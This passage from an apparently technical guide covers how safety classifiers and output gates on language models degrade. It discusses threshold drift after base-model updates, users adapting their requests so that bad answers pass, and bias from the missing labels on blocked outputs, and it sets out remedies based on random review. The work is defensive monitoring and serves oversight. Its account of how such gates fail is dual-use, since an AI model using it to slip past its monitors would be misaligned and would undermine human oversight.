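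New kinds of input often change the feature values before anyone has labeled examples of them. If the average answer length doubles in a week, the operator should find out which users or documents account for it. A steady flag rate does not prove safety, because a rise in false alarms can hide a fall in recall.

The gate's average confidence is a poor warning sign that the gate has stopped working. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated changes to a base model by adding noise to the embeddings that a toxicity classifier used. AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to 0.50, while average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifier was more than 80% confident in 72% of its wrong decisions. The paper describes the noise as 2% of the embedding's length, but independent noise of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions adds up to about 60% of that length. The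 experiment is therefore weak evidence that small updates destroy a classifier, though it is still good evidence about confidence.

Updating the base model can change a classifier's false positive rate at a fixed threshold, even when the classifier still ranks inputs about as well as before. Shire and Kim measured this on real updates of public models. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold for a 1% false positive rate, and kept both probe and threshold after the update. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and at least halved in 1, while AUROC, which measures ranking, never changed by more than 0.0058.

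| Update | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to its instruction-tuned version | False positive rate | 1.01% | 15.12% |
| | AUROC | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | Recall | 73.8% | 36.5% |
| | AUROC | 0.978 | 0.973 |

Most of the large changes came from instruction tuning, which alters a model more than an ordinary update does. Three of nine updates to later versions or training stages exceeded the limit of doubling or halving. The two sets of tests also used different prompt formats, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference.

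Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and counted how many the old threshold flagged. Across 156 tests on different layers of the models, this check caught 94% of the cases in which the false positive rate had doubled or halved, and gave a false alarm in 11% of the others. A check based on AUROC caught only 2% of those cases. Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the average false positive rate to within 2% of its target in all nine tests of the fix. It didn't always restore recall. In the first Mistral case, recall was 40% before the update and 35% after the fix.

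The probes classify prompts, and a harmless prompt stays harmless whichever model receives it. Changing the model causes more difficulty for an output gate, because the new model produces new answers and the old labels don't apply to them. The operator has to run the stored prompts again and label the new answers, which takes the least work for prompts that have a reference answer.

*RADE* (2026) suggests a useful first measure, the share of stored requests for which the system's decision changes between versions. If 40 of 500 requests change from "release" to "withhold" or the reverse, the share is 8%, and someone can read all 40. Some decisions change without any update because base models sample their text, so the operator should run the old version twice to see how often this happens. The measure misses a change from a right answer to a wrong one if the gate releases both.

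A feature may go missing without causing an error message, as with the empty list of log-probabilities described earlier. Counting the empty values for each feature every hour reveals the change quickly. If token probabilities are missing, the gate can switch to a second forest, trained without them and with its own threshold, until they return.

**Users who adapt** to the gate change how its features relate to answer quality. If staff notice that the gate withholds long answers, they may start asking for one-sentence replies. The answers become shorter but not more accurate, so the gate flags fewer of them and releases more bad ones. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this as a loop in which each new version of a classifier changes people's behaviour, and with it the data for the next version. The flag rate can fall because users have adapted or because the answers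 have improved, and telling which requires labels for released outputs.

### No feedback on blocked outputs

Users can rate only the answers they see. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives the example of bail, where a court has to release a defendant to find out whether that person would reoffend.

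Retraining makes the problem worse. A forest retrained on only the outputs released in the first worked example would learn from data with 2.3% bad outputs instead of 10%, without the 80 bad outputs that the old gate caught. If the old gate blocked nearly every answer with a very unlikely token, the few such answers in the new training data are mostly good. The new forest may then treat unlikely tokens as harmless and release the errors that the old gate stopped. Wrongful blocking can also last indefinitely. If the gate blocks every good answer about one product, no user sees those answers and can report that they were fine.

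*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* proves that repeatedly retraining a model only on the cases it accepts can leave it arbitrarily far from the right solution, even if people don't change their behaviour. The clinical filter with weekly retraining would face this problem once it started blocking answers.

The remedy is to review random samples of both blocked and released outputs. Rearranging the usual margin of error gives the approximate number needed for a 95% margin m around a share p:

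n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

Suppose the gate from the worked example handles 10,000 outputs a month. Measuring its 67% precision to within 5 percentage points takes about 340 blocked outputs. Measuring the 2.3% error rate among released outputs to within 1 point takes about 850 of them.

| | Outputs per month | Reviewed | Bad ones found | Outputs each one represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 1,200 | 340 | about 227 | 3.5 |
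| Released | 8,800 | 850 | about 19 | 10.4 |

Scaling up the sample results gives about 800 bad outputs blocked and 200 released, so recall is about 80%. The margin of error on the released outputs alone means recall could be anywhere from 74% to 88%. At three minutes each, the reviews take about 60 hours. An operator with less time can combine samples from several months if nothing important changed between them.

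The reviewed outputs can also go into the next training set if they are weighted. Of the 1,190 outputs reviewed, 21% are bad, about twice the real share. Counting each blocked output 3.5 times and each released one 10.4 times corrects this. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) describes this method, inverse propensity weighting, and warns that it becomes unstable when the chance of selection is small. If the operator reviewed only 88 released outputs, each would count 100 times, and one wrong label could add 100 bad outputs to the estimate.

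The samples must be random, because reviewing only the blocked outputs that users complain about, or only those with scores near the threshold, reintroduces the bias. When only users can supply the label, as with code suggestions, the operator has to release a small random share of the outputs that the gate would block. This is reasonable when a bad output wastes a few seconds, but when it could cause serious harm, reviewers should label the blocked outputs without releasing them.
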